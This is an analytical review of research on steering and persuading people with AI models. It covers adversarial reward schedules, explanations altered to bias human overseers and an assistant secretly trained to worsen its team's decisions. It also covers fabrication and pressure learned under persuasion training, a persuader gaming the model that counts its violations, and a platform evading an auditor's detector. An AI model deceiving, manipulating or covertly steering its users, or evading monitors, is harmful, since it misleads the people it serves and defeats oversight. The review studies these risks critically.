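The 70% result shows that the adversary could steer people, but a clever psychologist might have done as well without a model. The task with the two squares came from a competition designed to test this. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) contrasts "choice architecture", which relies on psychological rules of thumb, with "choice engineering", which uses a quantitative model to calculate the best design. There are about 6 × 10<sup>46</sup> ways to place 25 rewards on each square over 100 rounds. An engineer with a good model can search these for the most effective schedule, while an architect might follow the rule of thumb that first impressions last and put the target's rewards first.

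To see how much a model could add, Dan and Loewenstein simulated players who follow Q-learning, a standard theory of how people learn from rewards. The player keeps an estimate Q of each option's value and updates it after choosing that option:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

If the learning rate α is 0.2 and a square's estimate is 0.5, a reward raises the estimate to 0.6 and a miss lowers it to 0.4. The estimate for the unchosen square stays the same, so a hidden reward has no effect.

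Against these players, the intuitive schedule produced a 55% preference for the target, and the best schedule calculated from Q-learning produced 64%. A schedule calculated from CATIE, a different model of choice, produced only 53%, slightly less than the intuitive schedule. When the schedule could respond to each choice, the Q-learning version reached 70% and the CATIE version 52%. Dezfouli and colleagues also found that steering was less effective when the model didn't match the chooser. Their adversary for Q-learning players achieved only 58% against the network that imitated humans.

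The accuracy figures for a ready-made model such as Centaur come from predicting a person's next choice given that person's real history, but an adversary who wants to steer choices needs a model that can play whole games, basing each choice on its own earlier ones. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on this, using a task in which people choose repeatedly between two options to find the one that pays. The games Centaur generated did not match human play.

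The competition tested its entries on 3,521 people. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the best schedule was designed using CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, including following trends and repeating the last choice. That schedule beat those based on Q-learning and intuition. But this comparison appears to cover only schedules that entrants fixed in advance. The strongest entry overall could respond to each choice, and it was designed by intuition.

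*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes this entry, called RaCaS. RaCaS is based on the idea that people like to feel they have worked out a pattern. At first, every second click on the target earns a reward, then every third, then every fourth. If the player tries the other square, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again. RaCaS places most of the other square's rewards in rounds when the player is likely to be following the pattern, or at the end. The 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time.

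That is nearly the same as the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary achieved under the same limits, though with different participants. The winning engineered schedule had only a narrow lead over the other fixed schedules. Shani-Narkiss recalls in *Behind RaCaS* that the team's best intuitive schedule reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner's result.

In this task, the model did not steer choices more strongly than a good human idea did. Its advantage is that nobody has to think of the idea. RaCaS was inspired by colleagues who kept saying, while testing earlier schedules, that they had figured out the logic, and its designers then refined the schedule by hand. Dezfouli and colleagues' method found its own strategy from recorded choices, and it did the same for two unrelated tasks. A company that wanted to steer people in many different situations would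 find such a method much more useful than one good strategy.

Players who split their choices fairly evenly against RaCaS won 28 cents on average, and the rest won 24.6 cents. The more strongly players favoured either square, the less they tended to earn.

### Changing the explanation and leaving the advice alone

The experiment closest to human oversight involves people deciding whether to follow an AI system's advice. The system often also explains its prediction by scoring how much each fact counted for or against it. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (NeurIPS 2024), Li and Yin asked whether someone could use a model of these people to change their decisions by altering only the explanation.

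Li and Yin used four tasks: judging whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, whether a text is biased, and whether a text is toxic. Between 42 and 80 people per task made 15 decisions each, with ordinary or randomly altered explanations. Li and Yin then fitted a small network, on at most 1,200 decisions, to predict the decision from the facts of the case, the AI's prediction and the explanation. The network was right 65% to 79% of the time. It used no information about the individual, so it modeled a typical participant.

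To steer someone, a program adjusts the explanation scores step by step until the network predicts the desired decision. The scores' total must still support the AI's actual prediction. Suppose the AI predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000, and the explanation gives +0.5 for her education, +0.3 for her occupation and −0.1 for her working hours. Scores of +0.2, +0.3 and −0.4 also have a positive total, but they make the prediction look much less certain. The program doesn't need access to the AI system that gave the advice.

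Li and Yin first used this method to make people's judgements less fair. The altered explanations pushed participants to judge that men had high incomes and women did not, or that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In the text tasks, the explanations favoured one political side or one group of victims. In three of the four tasks, participants' errors were significantly more lopsided than those of people who saw ordinary explanations, though in each case on only one of the two measures of unfairness. The effect on toxicity judgements was too weak to be conclusive.

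The researchers then used the same behaviour models to help people, changing only the target from a biased decision to the best available estimate of the right one. The resulting explanations made participants significantly more accurate in the same three tasks. They made no difference on the toxicity task, perhaps because participants were already right more than 80% of the time.

The two uses needed different information. To make people's decisions unfair, the program only had to look up the sex or race of the person being judged, or the text's political leaning or target. To make decisions more accurate, it needed an estimate of the correct answer, which Li and Yin obtained by combining people's unaided judgements with the AI's prediction. As with the overseer error models described earlier, the helpful use depends on some independent way of getting closer to the truth.

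Participants rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than ordinary ones, whichever way the alterations pushed their decisions. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect the manipulation, but the evidence is indirect, since each participant saw only one kind of explanation and the survey didn't ask whether anything looked tampered with. Someone who had been warned, or who could compare two explanations of the same case, might do better, though an overseer in an ordinary job would usually have neither advantage.

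Later work has studied trust that builds up over time. In *Learning to Lie*, teams of three people answered trivia questions with an AI assistant that was secretly working against them. The assistant modeled how their trust in it changed and used the model to worsen the team's decisions. This worked both with a model based on earlier research and with one learned from data.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, used simulations, with no human participants, to study when bad advice from such an assistant does the most damage. A few attacks at moments of high trust did more damage than constant attacks, because people who see an AI make mistakes stop relying on it. The selfish trustee likewise profited most after a generous start. Of 9,275 papers on attacks that use misleading inputs, Fan and colleagues found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

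### Detecting steering from records of behaviour

If a model of the chooser can be used to design a steering strategy, a similar model might be used to detect one in use. In *Attractor Inversion* (ICML 2026), George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to detect steering from logs of what people chose and what they received. They studied two of the tasks from Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment, the two-option task and the response-inhibition task, and fitted networks with only four internal units, small enough to inspect.

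The method looks for "fixed points", the levels at which a person's preference for an option would settle if they kept choosing it and got no reward. The fixed point was −0.24 in normal play and +1.11 under the adversary. If these are log-odds of choosing the option, they correspond to probabilities of about 44% and 75%. In normal play, people would lose interest in an option that gave no reward, but the adversary's rewards had changed how people learned, so that they would keep choosing it.

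An auditor could fit such a network to each user's log, calculate the fixed point, and flag users whose values fell outside the normal range. Individual flags would mean little, because if the normal range covered 99% of ordinary users, a platform with a million users and no steering would still produce 10,000 flags. An unusual number of flags would be stronger evidence of steering, though a popular new feature could also cause it.

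George and colleagues also found that they could predict who would be susceptible before any steering began. A person's fixed point beforehand correlated at −0.60 with how strongly the adversary affected them, and 36% of people resisted the adversary. The researchers present this predictability as a way to identify and protect people at risk.

Someone who wants to steer choices can make the same calculation, and the platform that controls the rewards usually has the logs already. With a correlation of this size, and the assumptions used earlier for the firm choosing whom to call, the tenth of users who look most susceptible would average about one standard deviation above the mean in susceptibility. The platform could concentrate on them and leave the resistant third alone, which would also reduce the number of people likely to complain. It could also train its adversary to keep every user's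 fixed point inside the auditor's normal range, though this would make the steering somewhat less effective.

The correlation may overstate how much anyone can learn about susceptibility in advance. The slope was −0.86 units of log-odds per unit of log-odds, which suggests that George and colleagues measured susceptibility as the change from the starting point. If so, two people who start 1 unit apart end up only 0.14 apart on average, and people who start further away move further largely because the adversary steers everyone to about the same place. Random error in the first measurement would also create a negative correlation, since an estimate that is too low makes the later change look bigger. The finding needs to be tested on new people, with the predictions recorded before the steering starts.

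### When people believe that an AI can predict them

People may also change their choices simply because they think an AI has predicted them. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this on 1,305 people in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about rational choice. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both boxes. The contents are fixed before the participant chooses, and the participant doesn't know the prediction.

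Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking Box B alone, whatever the AI predicted. Yet if the AI is usually right, people who take only Box B will usually get $3, and people who take both will usually get $1. Philosophers disagree about which argument should decide the choice.

When a random device filled Box B, 26% of participants in the first study and about 15% in a larger second study gave up the guaranteed dollar. When participants falsely believed that an AI had made a prediction, the shares rose to 41% in the first study and between 42% and 45% in the second. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no difference.

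Across both studies, about 43% of people who faced the AI gave up the dollar. This would lower average earnings by 10.7%, from $4 to $3.57, if Box B were always full, and by 42.9%, from $1 to $0.57, if it were always empty. With an accurate predictor, people who took one box would have earned more than those who took both.

Participants did not think the AI was especially accurate, though. In the second study, they put its accuracy at about 62% on average. Even someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted should take only Box B if

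3p > 1 + 3(1 − p)

where p is the AI's accuracy, and this requires p to be above two-thirds. At 62%, taking one box is worth $1.86 on this reasoning and taking both is worth $2.14. People who took one box also had much the same opinion of the AI's accuracy as people who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that some people are more inclined than others to act in line with what they expect themselves to do.

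Predictions by human experts also produce this effect. In hypothetical stories about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and freelance work, people made the equivalent choice 10.6% of the time with no prediction, 26.7% when an AI made the prediction and 36.6% when a human expert did.

In a final study, participants played five rounds and learned the prediction after each one. For some participants, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. More and more of them did so, and over the whole study the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people who kept opening an empty box learned to take the dollar. Either way, accuracy rose because participants changed their choices, so a company that acts on its predictions can't treat better accuracy as proof of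 a better model.

### How close these tasks come to real decisions

In 2021, Dezfouli's employer, the Australian research agency CSIRO, quoted him calling the adversary research theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering". Participants in those experiments earned 40 cents plus a cent for each reward, and had no reason to care whether they clicked left or right. Real customers have habits, budgets and opinions that anyone trying to steer their choices has to overcome.

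Attempts to influence people outside the laboratory have much smaller effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of "nudges", small changes to how a choice appears, such as a different default. After correction for the tendency to publish only successes, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues regard 1.16 as a minimum for what RaCaS could achieve with better tuning. That is plausible for the same task, but the result is weak evidence about shopping or voting.

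The adversaries also had an unusual amount of control, far more than a supermarket has. They set the outcome of every choice, or the order of everything a participant saw, for up to 350 rounds. The closest real cases are probably mobile games, social-media feeds, and apps that offer jobs to drivers or couriers, where one company decides many times a day who gets a reward and when. A delivery company that wanted couriers to work late could offer its best-paid jobs in the evening until they had formed the habit, then gradually offer fewer of those jobs.

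Unlike the researchers, such a company would not have to distribute rewards equally. It would also have less need for a model of its users, because a platform with millions of users could correct its strategy on live data. Dezfouli and colleagues trained against a model because real participants were too slow and too few, and the preference for the target fell from 76.4% in simulation to 70% in the experiment with real people.

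Li and Yin's tasks are more realistic, since people do review AI predictions about defendants and harmful posts. But their participants were online workers with a possible $1 bonus, not judges or professional moderators. Steering was weakest on the toxicity task, which people already did well, so experienced overseers may be harder to steer in either direction.

All of these methods also depend on feedback or on many similar decisions. A person may choose a mortgage or vote in a referendum only once, so anyone trying to steer that choice can't use a long series of rewards and has to rely mainly on what the person reads or hears beforehand.

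## Whether knowing the individual makes AI persuasion stronger

In the largest experiment so far, personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Predicting how people would react to a reply, without any profile of them, sometimes helped much more. A chatbot that argues with someone about politics can influence them only through words, not by controlling their rewards or the order of their tasks. Knowing the person might help it choose those words, since an argument about class sizes could persuade a parent but bore a pensioner. Fears about AI persuasion often centre on this kind of tailoring, partly because of widely publicised claims that the firm Cambridge Analytica used it in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election.

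### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes a study in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The statements covered 707 issues. In the main groups, the model tried to persuade the participant of a set position, and conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The effect is the difference in average final rating between these groups and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

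The researchers varied several things at once, which lets them compare the contributions on one scale.

| What changed | Effect without the change (points) | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o holds a conversation instead of writing a 200-word message | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's basic training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
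| A reward model chooses the replies of open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| A reward model chooses the replies of commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| The prompt asks for facts and evidence, not just persuasion | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| The model has personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed mainly in how OpenAI trained them after their initial training. Other developers' choices seem to matter too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

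Personal information added the least of anything in the table. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three ways of using it. They put the participant's first rating and written reasons into the prompt. They fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party. They also gave all of it to the reward model that chose the replies. No method added more than one point in any experiment. Participants revealed a good deal about their views as they talked, and even chatbots without a profile could respond to that, so the 0.4 points measure only what the profile added.

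A gain this small could arise because the chatbot often picks the wrong argument for a person, or because the choice of argument makes little difference. Suppose argument A moves half the population by 12 points and the other half by 6, and argument B does the reverse. Using either one on everybody moves opinion by 9 points on average, while always choosing the better one for each person would move it by 12. A chatbot that chose correctly 57% of the time would move opinion by 9.4 points, a gain of about the size the experiment found. But a chatbot that always chose correctly would also gain only 0.4 points if the better argument moved each person just 0.8 points further than the other.

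Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues say their result supports theories in which people differ only slightly in what persuades them. If so, better data about individuals would not make AI much more persuasive. But since digital twins predict individuals poorly, the chatbots may have been bad at finding the right argument for each person. A better predictor could then raise the gain in the example from 0.4 points towards 3. The experiment's results fit both explanations.

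### Predicting the reaction without a profile

The persuasion training in the same study relied on prediction. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations between participants and GPT-4o, together with the change in each participant's opinion. Given the conversation so far, the reward model predicted how much a possible next reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change.

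A seller who scores hundreds of messages before sending one does the same thing. The basic version of this reward model predicts how someone will react to a reply from what they have already said, without needing their age, name or purchase history. The experiment's evidence that personalisation adds little therefore doesn't show that prediction adds little.

When the reward model chose their replies, the persuasive effect of two Llama models rose by nearly a third. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, became at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the same models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations did not reliably change how persuasive they were. One possible reason is that some of those conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, so the models learned to copy weak arguments along with good ones.

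A rough calculation shows how much repeated selection can achieve. If the true effects of the 12 replies follow a normal distribution, the reply with the highest prediction beats the average reply by

gain per turn = 1.63 × r × s

where r is the correlation between predicted and true effects, and s is the standard deviation of the true effects. With r = 0.2 and s = 1 point, the chatbot gains 0.33 points per turn, or 2.3 points over seven turns if the gains add up. These values are only an illustration, but weak prediction pays here as it did for the firm choosing whom to call.

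The formula also suggests why commercial models gained so little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suspect that these models' replies are more alike, which would make s smaller and leave the reward model less to choose from. They also had the reward model choose only among replies that used the same persuasion strategy, and they expect choosing across strategies to work better.

This selection does not favour true claims, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points on the Llama models. The same danger arises when a developer trains a chatbot on predicted approval.

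### More claims in less time

The chatbots' most effective strategy was to supply facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and personal stories, both did worse than a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Comparing the strategies, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim went with 0.3 extra points of persuasion. PsyPost reported a similar result from trials by Lin and colleagues on voters in several countries, where chatbots that could not use facts and evidence lost more than half of their effect.

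AI can persuade people even when some of its claims are false. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at first. In that combination, 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The inaccuracy seems to be mostly a by-product, because telling one model to make things up produced more false claims without more persuasion. Accuracy matters more when the conclusion itself is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that chatbots could both raise and lower belief in conspiracy theories, and that telling them to give only accurate information made them much worse at raising it.

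The strongest evidence about speed and volume comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments, all with analysis plans registered in advance, included 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

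Talking with an AI moved opinion by about 13 points. The debaters moved it by 8.3, professional fundraising canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, these debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, still 4.1 less than the AI.

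The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The restriction changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which matters more. But participants' ratings fit the explanation that making more claims persuades more. They rated the restricted AI much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, and only somewhat lower on how well it understood them.

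None of this requires knowing the individual. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

Making more claims may partly substitute for personalisation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that more claims give each person a better chance of meeting one that appeals to them. If one claim in ten appeals to any given person, and different claims appeal to different people, then 12 claims have a 72% chance of including at least one that appeals, and 37 claims have a 98% chance. A persuader who can make 37 claims would therefore gain little from knowing in advance which one to use. If this explanation is right, personal data should matter more in an advertisement or a text message, which has room for only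 one or two claims.

The AI was also better than the canvassers at persuading people to give money. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But the effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months after a policy conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

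### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who hadn't agreed to a political argument. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot instructed to secretly argue against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used the same chatbot without this instruction. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

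Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 percentage point for the hidden argument and 21 for the open conversation.

The covert chatbot could argue only when a user mentioned the policy, so the comparison combines how persuasive each reply was with how often the chatbot had a chance to make one. Users who never mentioned the policy counted towards the covert average without reading an argument. The result is good evidence that a hidden slant on one policy does little in everyday use, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the subject came up every day. The comparison was also not mainly a test of personalisation, because arguing against someone's opinion on a policy requires no other information about them.

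A shopping assistant doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up, because the customer raises it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied hidden commercial influence on 2,012 people choosing an e-book. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI can get people to make purchases. The 1-point result for politics is therefore a poor guide to AI's effect on sales.

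Lack of opportunity may also explain why AI persuasion is hard to find outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to persuasive AI, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes the ability to persuade from the harder task of turning that ability into influence. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to observe, so the apparent absence of AI persuasion is weaker evidence than the field experiment.

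### Why some studies find that personalisation works

The best-known evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They arranged 600 short debates in which 900 participants argued for an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. They told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to choose its arguments.

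GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who had none. Without the information, the increase was 21.9%, which could easily be chance. Human opponents did no better when they had the information.

The 81.2% figure combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the information's effect, an estimated 48.7% increase in the odds of greater agreement. If 30 people in 100 would reach a certain level of agreement without it, about 39 would reach that level with it. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error. The correct 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the result is compatible with either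 no effect or a very large one.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still repeats the misleading comparison, citing the 81.2% figure as the advantage over a persuader without personal data. It also describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive. But in its own study, every group that read a persuasive message received a personalised one, so the study cannot measure what personalisation adds.

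Small experiments are also unlikely to detect an effect of this size. If final opinions, adjusted for people's initial opinions, have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment with 150 people per group, as in the GPT-4 debates, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6.5 points. The same chance of detecting a 0.43-point difference would require about 34,000 people per group. Most small studies would therefore miss an effect this small, and any that detected it would greatly overestimate it.

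There may also be a real difference. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences in each stage of the debate. If making many claims can substitute for knowing about the person, six facts about the participant should help more in these short exchanges than in a long conversation with many claims. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying both message length and personal data in the same experiment.

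Other studies disagree partly because they personalise in very different ways. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to judge an invented flood-protection budget. An AI assistant then argued against the experts' advice, and for some participants it explained its points with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. When the assistant's tone was neutral, these analogies made it less persuasive by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. A warm tone with praise and emojis, without the analogies, reduced its persuasiveness by a similar amount. When the assistant combined the analogies with the warm tone, it was about as persuasive as when it used neither.

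That experiment gave everyone the same arguments and used personal data only to add analogies, which were about 21 words long and contained no information about floods. A flood engineer and a keen gardener might respond to different arguments about the budget, but the assistant had no chance to find them. The result is a warning about clumsy personalisation and has little bearing on a system that predicts which argument will work.

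Personalisation can also make a message less persuasive if it rests on a wrong guess about the reader. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two experiments. Appeals that suited the reader's demographic group did better than generic ones in only one experiment, while appeals written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both. If a wrong guess loses twice as much as a right guess gains, personalising is worthwhile only when more than two-thirds of guesses are right. A persuader working from an inferred profile may therefore do better with a generic message.

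Yazan and colleagues also describe how a missing comparison group can make personalisation look effective. In three of Lin and colleagues' experiments, personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy in an after-the-fact analysis. A fourth experiment included chatbots that did not personalise, and the difference in persuasion was not significant. A chatbot can refer to people's circumstances more often when they have talked openly about them, and such people may be easier to persuade anyway. Another experiment, led by Thomas Costello, personalised every persuasive conversation, so it had no generic ones for comparison. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared tailored messages and conversation with a single generic message, and found that neither was much more persuasive. Their result for conversation conflicts with that of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, who found a clear advantage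 for conversation in a much larger sample.

Some of the favourable studies measure how persuasive people find a message, which isn't the same as measuring whether it changes their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes. It cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they donated.

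In one of the few tests outside a survey, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, without telling the users. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that 1,783 comments earned 137 "deltas", the mark users give when a comment has changed their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary of the experiment, reports that personalised replies did best, but only slightly better than generic ones. The test was more realistic than most because it measured public statements by people discussing their own views, but it gives little reason to think that personalisation accounted for the AI's success.

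### What nobody has tested

All these chatbots had very little information about the people they were trying to persuade, in most cases a few demographic facts, an opinion or a short explanation. Teeny and Matz, cited by Yazan and colleagues, argue that demographics are a poor basis for personalisation because people may not care about the categories they fall into, and that personality traits and moral values should work better. ChatGPT and Claude already store facts about their users and use them to adapt later replies. After a few years, an assistant could have information about a user's finances, health worries and family quarrels, and about which of its past suggestions the user followed.

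Such an assistant would also have the user's trust. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI only with human persuaders who were strangers to the audience, and they caution that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows. Trust may help an AI in the same way. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans each discuss one of their economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. A warning that the chatbot was politically biased made it less persuasive. This shows that losing trust weakens persuasion, but the study didn't measure how much months of good advice would strengthen it.

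Familiarity could also make an assistant less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing with something they thought could not change its own mind. An assistant that remembers its user and often concedes might seem more like a person worth arguing with.

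Repeated contact has weakened AI persuasion in at least one experiment. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while either Claude or a paid human pushed them towards the right answer on some questions and a wrong one on others. They followed Claude 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. When the persuader was pushing a wrong answer, they followed Claude 45.7% of the time and the humans 35.4%. Claude's influence faded over the quiz, which Liu and colleagues attribute to people discovering that it was unreliable. But Claude was deliberately misleading on about half of the questions. An assistant that gave its user good advice for a year and misled them once, about a pension or a vote, would give them far less reason for suspicion.

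A long history with a user might also help an assistant time its persuasion and learn which of its claims the user never checks. Velez and colleagues' chatbot could not choose when to raise a subject. An assistant that reads its user's calendar and email could tell when a decision was coming and bring it up first. Experiments that only add a profile to a single conversation test neither advantage.

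In a direct test, two groups would use the same assistant for several months. The assistant would then argue for the same position in both groups, but use its stored history of each person in only one. A third group's assistant would choose replies with a reward model but no history, which would separate the effect of knowing the person from the effect of predicting how people react in general. With the same standard deviation of 20 points, about 700 people per group would be enough to detect a 3-point advantage. The companies that run popular assistants already have the users and the histories for such a test. Academic researchers would first have to persuade thousands of people to share personal information with an experimental chatbot, and later tell them that it had used this information to try to change their minds.

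## Simulated people for training persuaders and testing assistants

A company can test how its assistant treats a confused customer, or someone who is losing touch with reality, by having it talk to simulated users, which are language models playing such people. It can run thousands of these conversations before release without putting anyone at risk. The same software can also train an assistant to persuade people if the company changes only the scoring, so that the assistant is rewarded whenever the simulated users' stated beliefs shift in the direction the company wants.

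Both companies can also stop a conversation, return the simulated user to an earlier point and try something else, which is impossible with real people. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a safety test with simulated teenagers, compares how a conversation continues if the teenager accepts a chatbot's offer of help and if they decline it. A persuader in training can likewise attempt the same conversation several times, and training then reinforces whatever worked best.

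### Practising on a simulated juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied what a persuader learns when it is rewarded almost entirely for shifting a listener's belief. They used an existing set of 1,221 games based on the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The persuader plays a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror. Another language model plays the juror and reports a probability of conviction after each turn. The reward is the final probability minus the initial probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Any evidence that isn't on the list is a fabrication, so fabrications are easier to spot than in an open debate.

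The persuaders were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Before this training, the smaller model moved a stubborn juror from 10% to an average of 59%, and the larger one moved the juror to 47%. After it, both reached 96%. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Wei and colleagues also checked each game for 11 misaligned strategies, such as misrepresenting real evidence or pressing the juror to change their mind. The number of these strategies used per game rose by more than 25%. The models also fabricated more in two games they had not trained on, in which they had to persuade someone to view a house or follow nutrition advice.

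Fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure were among the strategies most strongly associated with belief change, even after the researchers allowed for the strength of each case. Honest logical appeals were also associated with belief change, and the reward didn't distinguish them from the other three.

Real jurors might react differently from simulated ones. In the large British experiment on political persuasion, a model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Some of what Wei and colleagues' models learned may therefore depend on simulated jurors being credulous. Such a model could still lie to the people who later talk to it, even when lying doesn't help persuade them.

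Telling the models which strategies to avoid and fine-tuning them on honest examples both worked at first, but most of the benefit disappeared during persuasion training. A separate exercise taught the models to recognise fabricated claims almost perfectly, but they still used misaligned strategies about as often as before.

Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy worked better, cutting the number of such strategies per game by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger one. The cuts were 72.1% and 60.5% when the models had first trained on honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini. With the penalty, however, training increased persuasion less. The average change in the juror's belief grew by about 76% and 132% with neither the penalty nor the honest examples, by 27.3% and 26.0% with the penalty alone, and by 31.0% and 48.5% with both.

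The same language model simulated the juror, set the penalties and counted the violations. A persuader could therefore have lowered its violation count partly by learning which violations that model fails to detect. A check by people, or at least by a different model, would show how much of the improvement was real.

### Rewards from inside the listener

A simulated listener can also give a persuader information that a real one would never reveal. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a persuader on simulated conversations about subjects such as healthcare, money and personal relationships. After each reply, a program makes a copy of the conversation and asks the listener model three yes-or-no questions, including whether the persuader has understood its worries and whether it is now more open to the proposal.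 The program reads the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", then discards the copy. The belief score B is the average over the three questions of

p<sub>yes</sub> − p<sub>no</sub>

and each of the persuader's turns earns half the change in B. If B rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the turn earns 0.2. The persuader can therefore learn which of its remarks helped, even in a conversation that ends in refusal.

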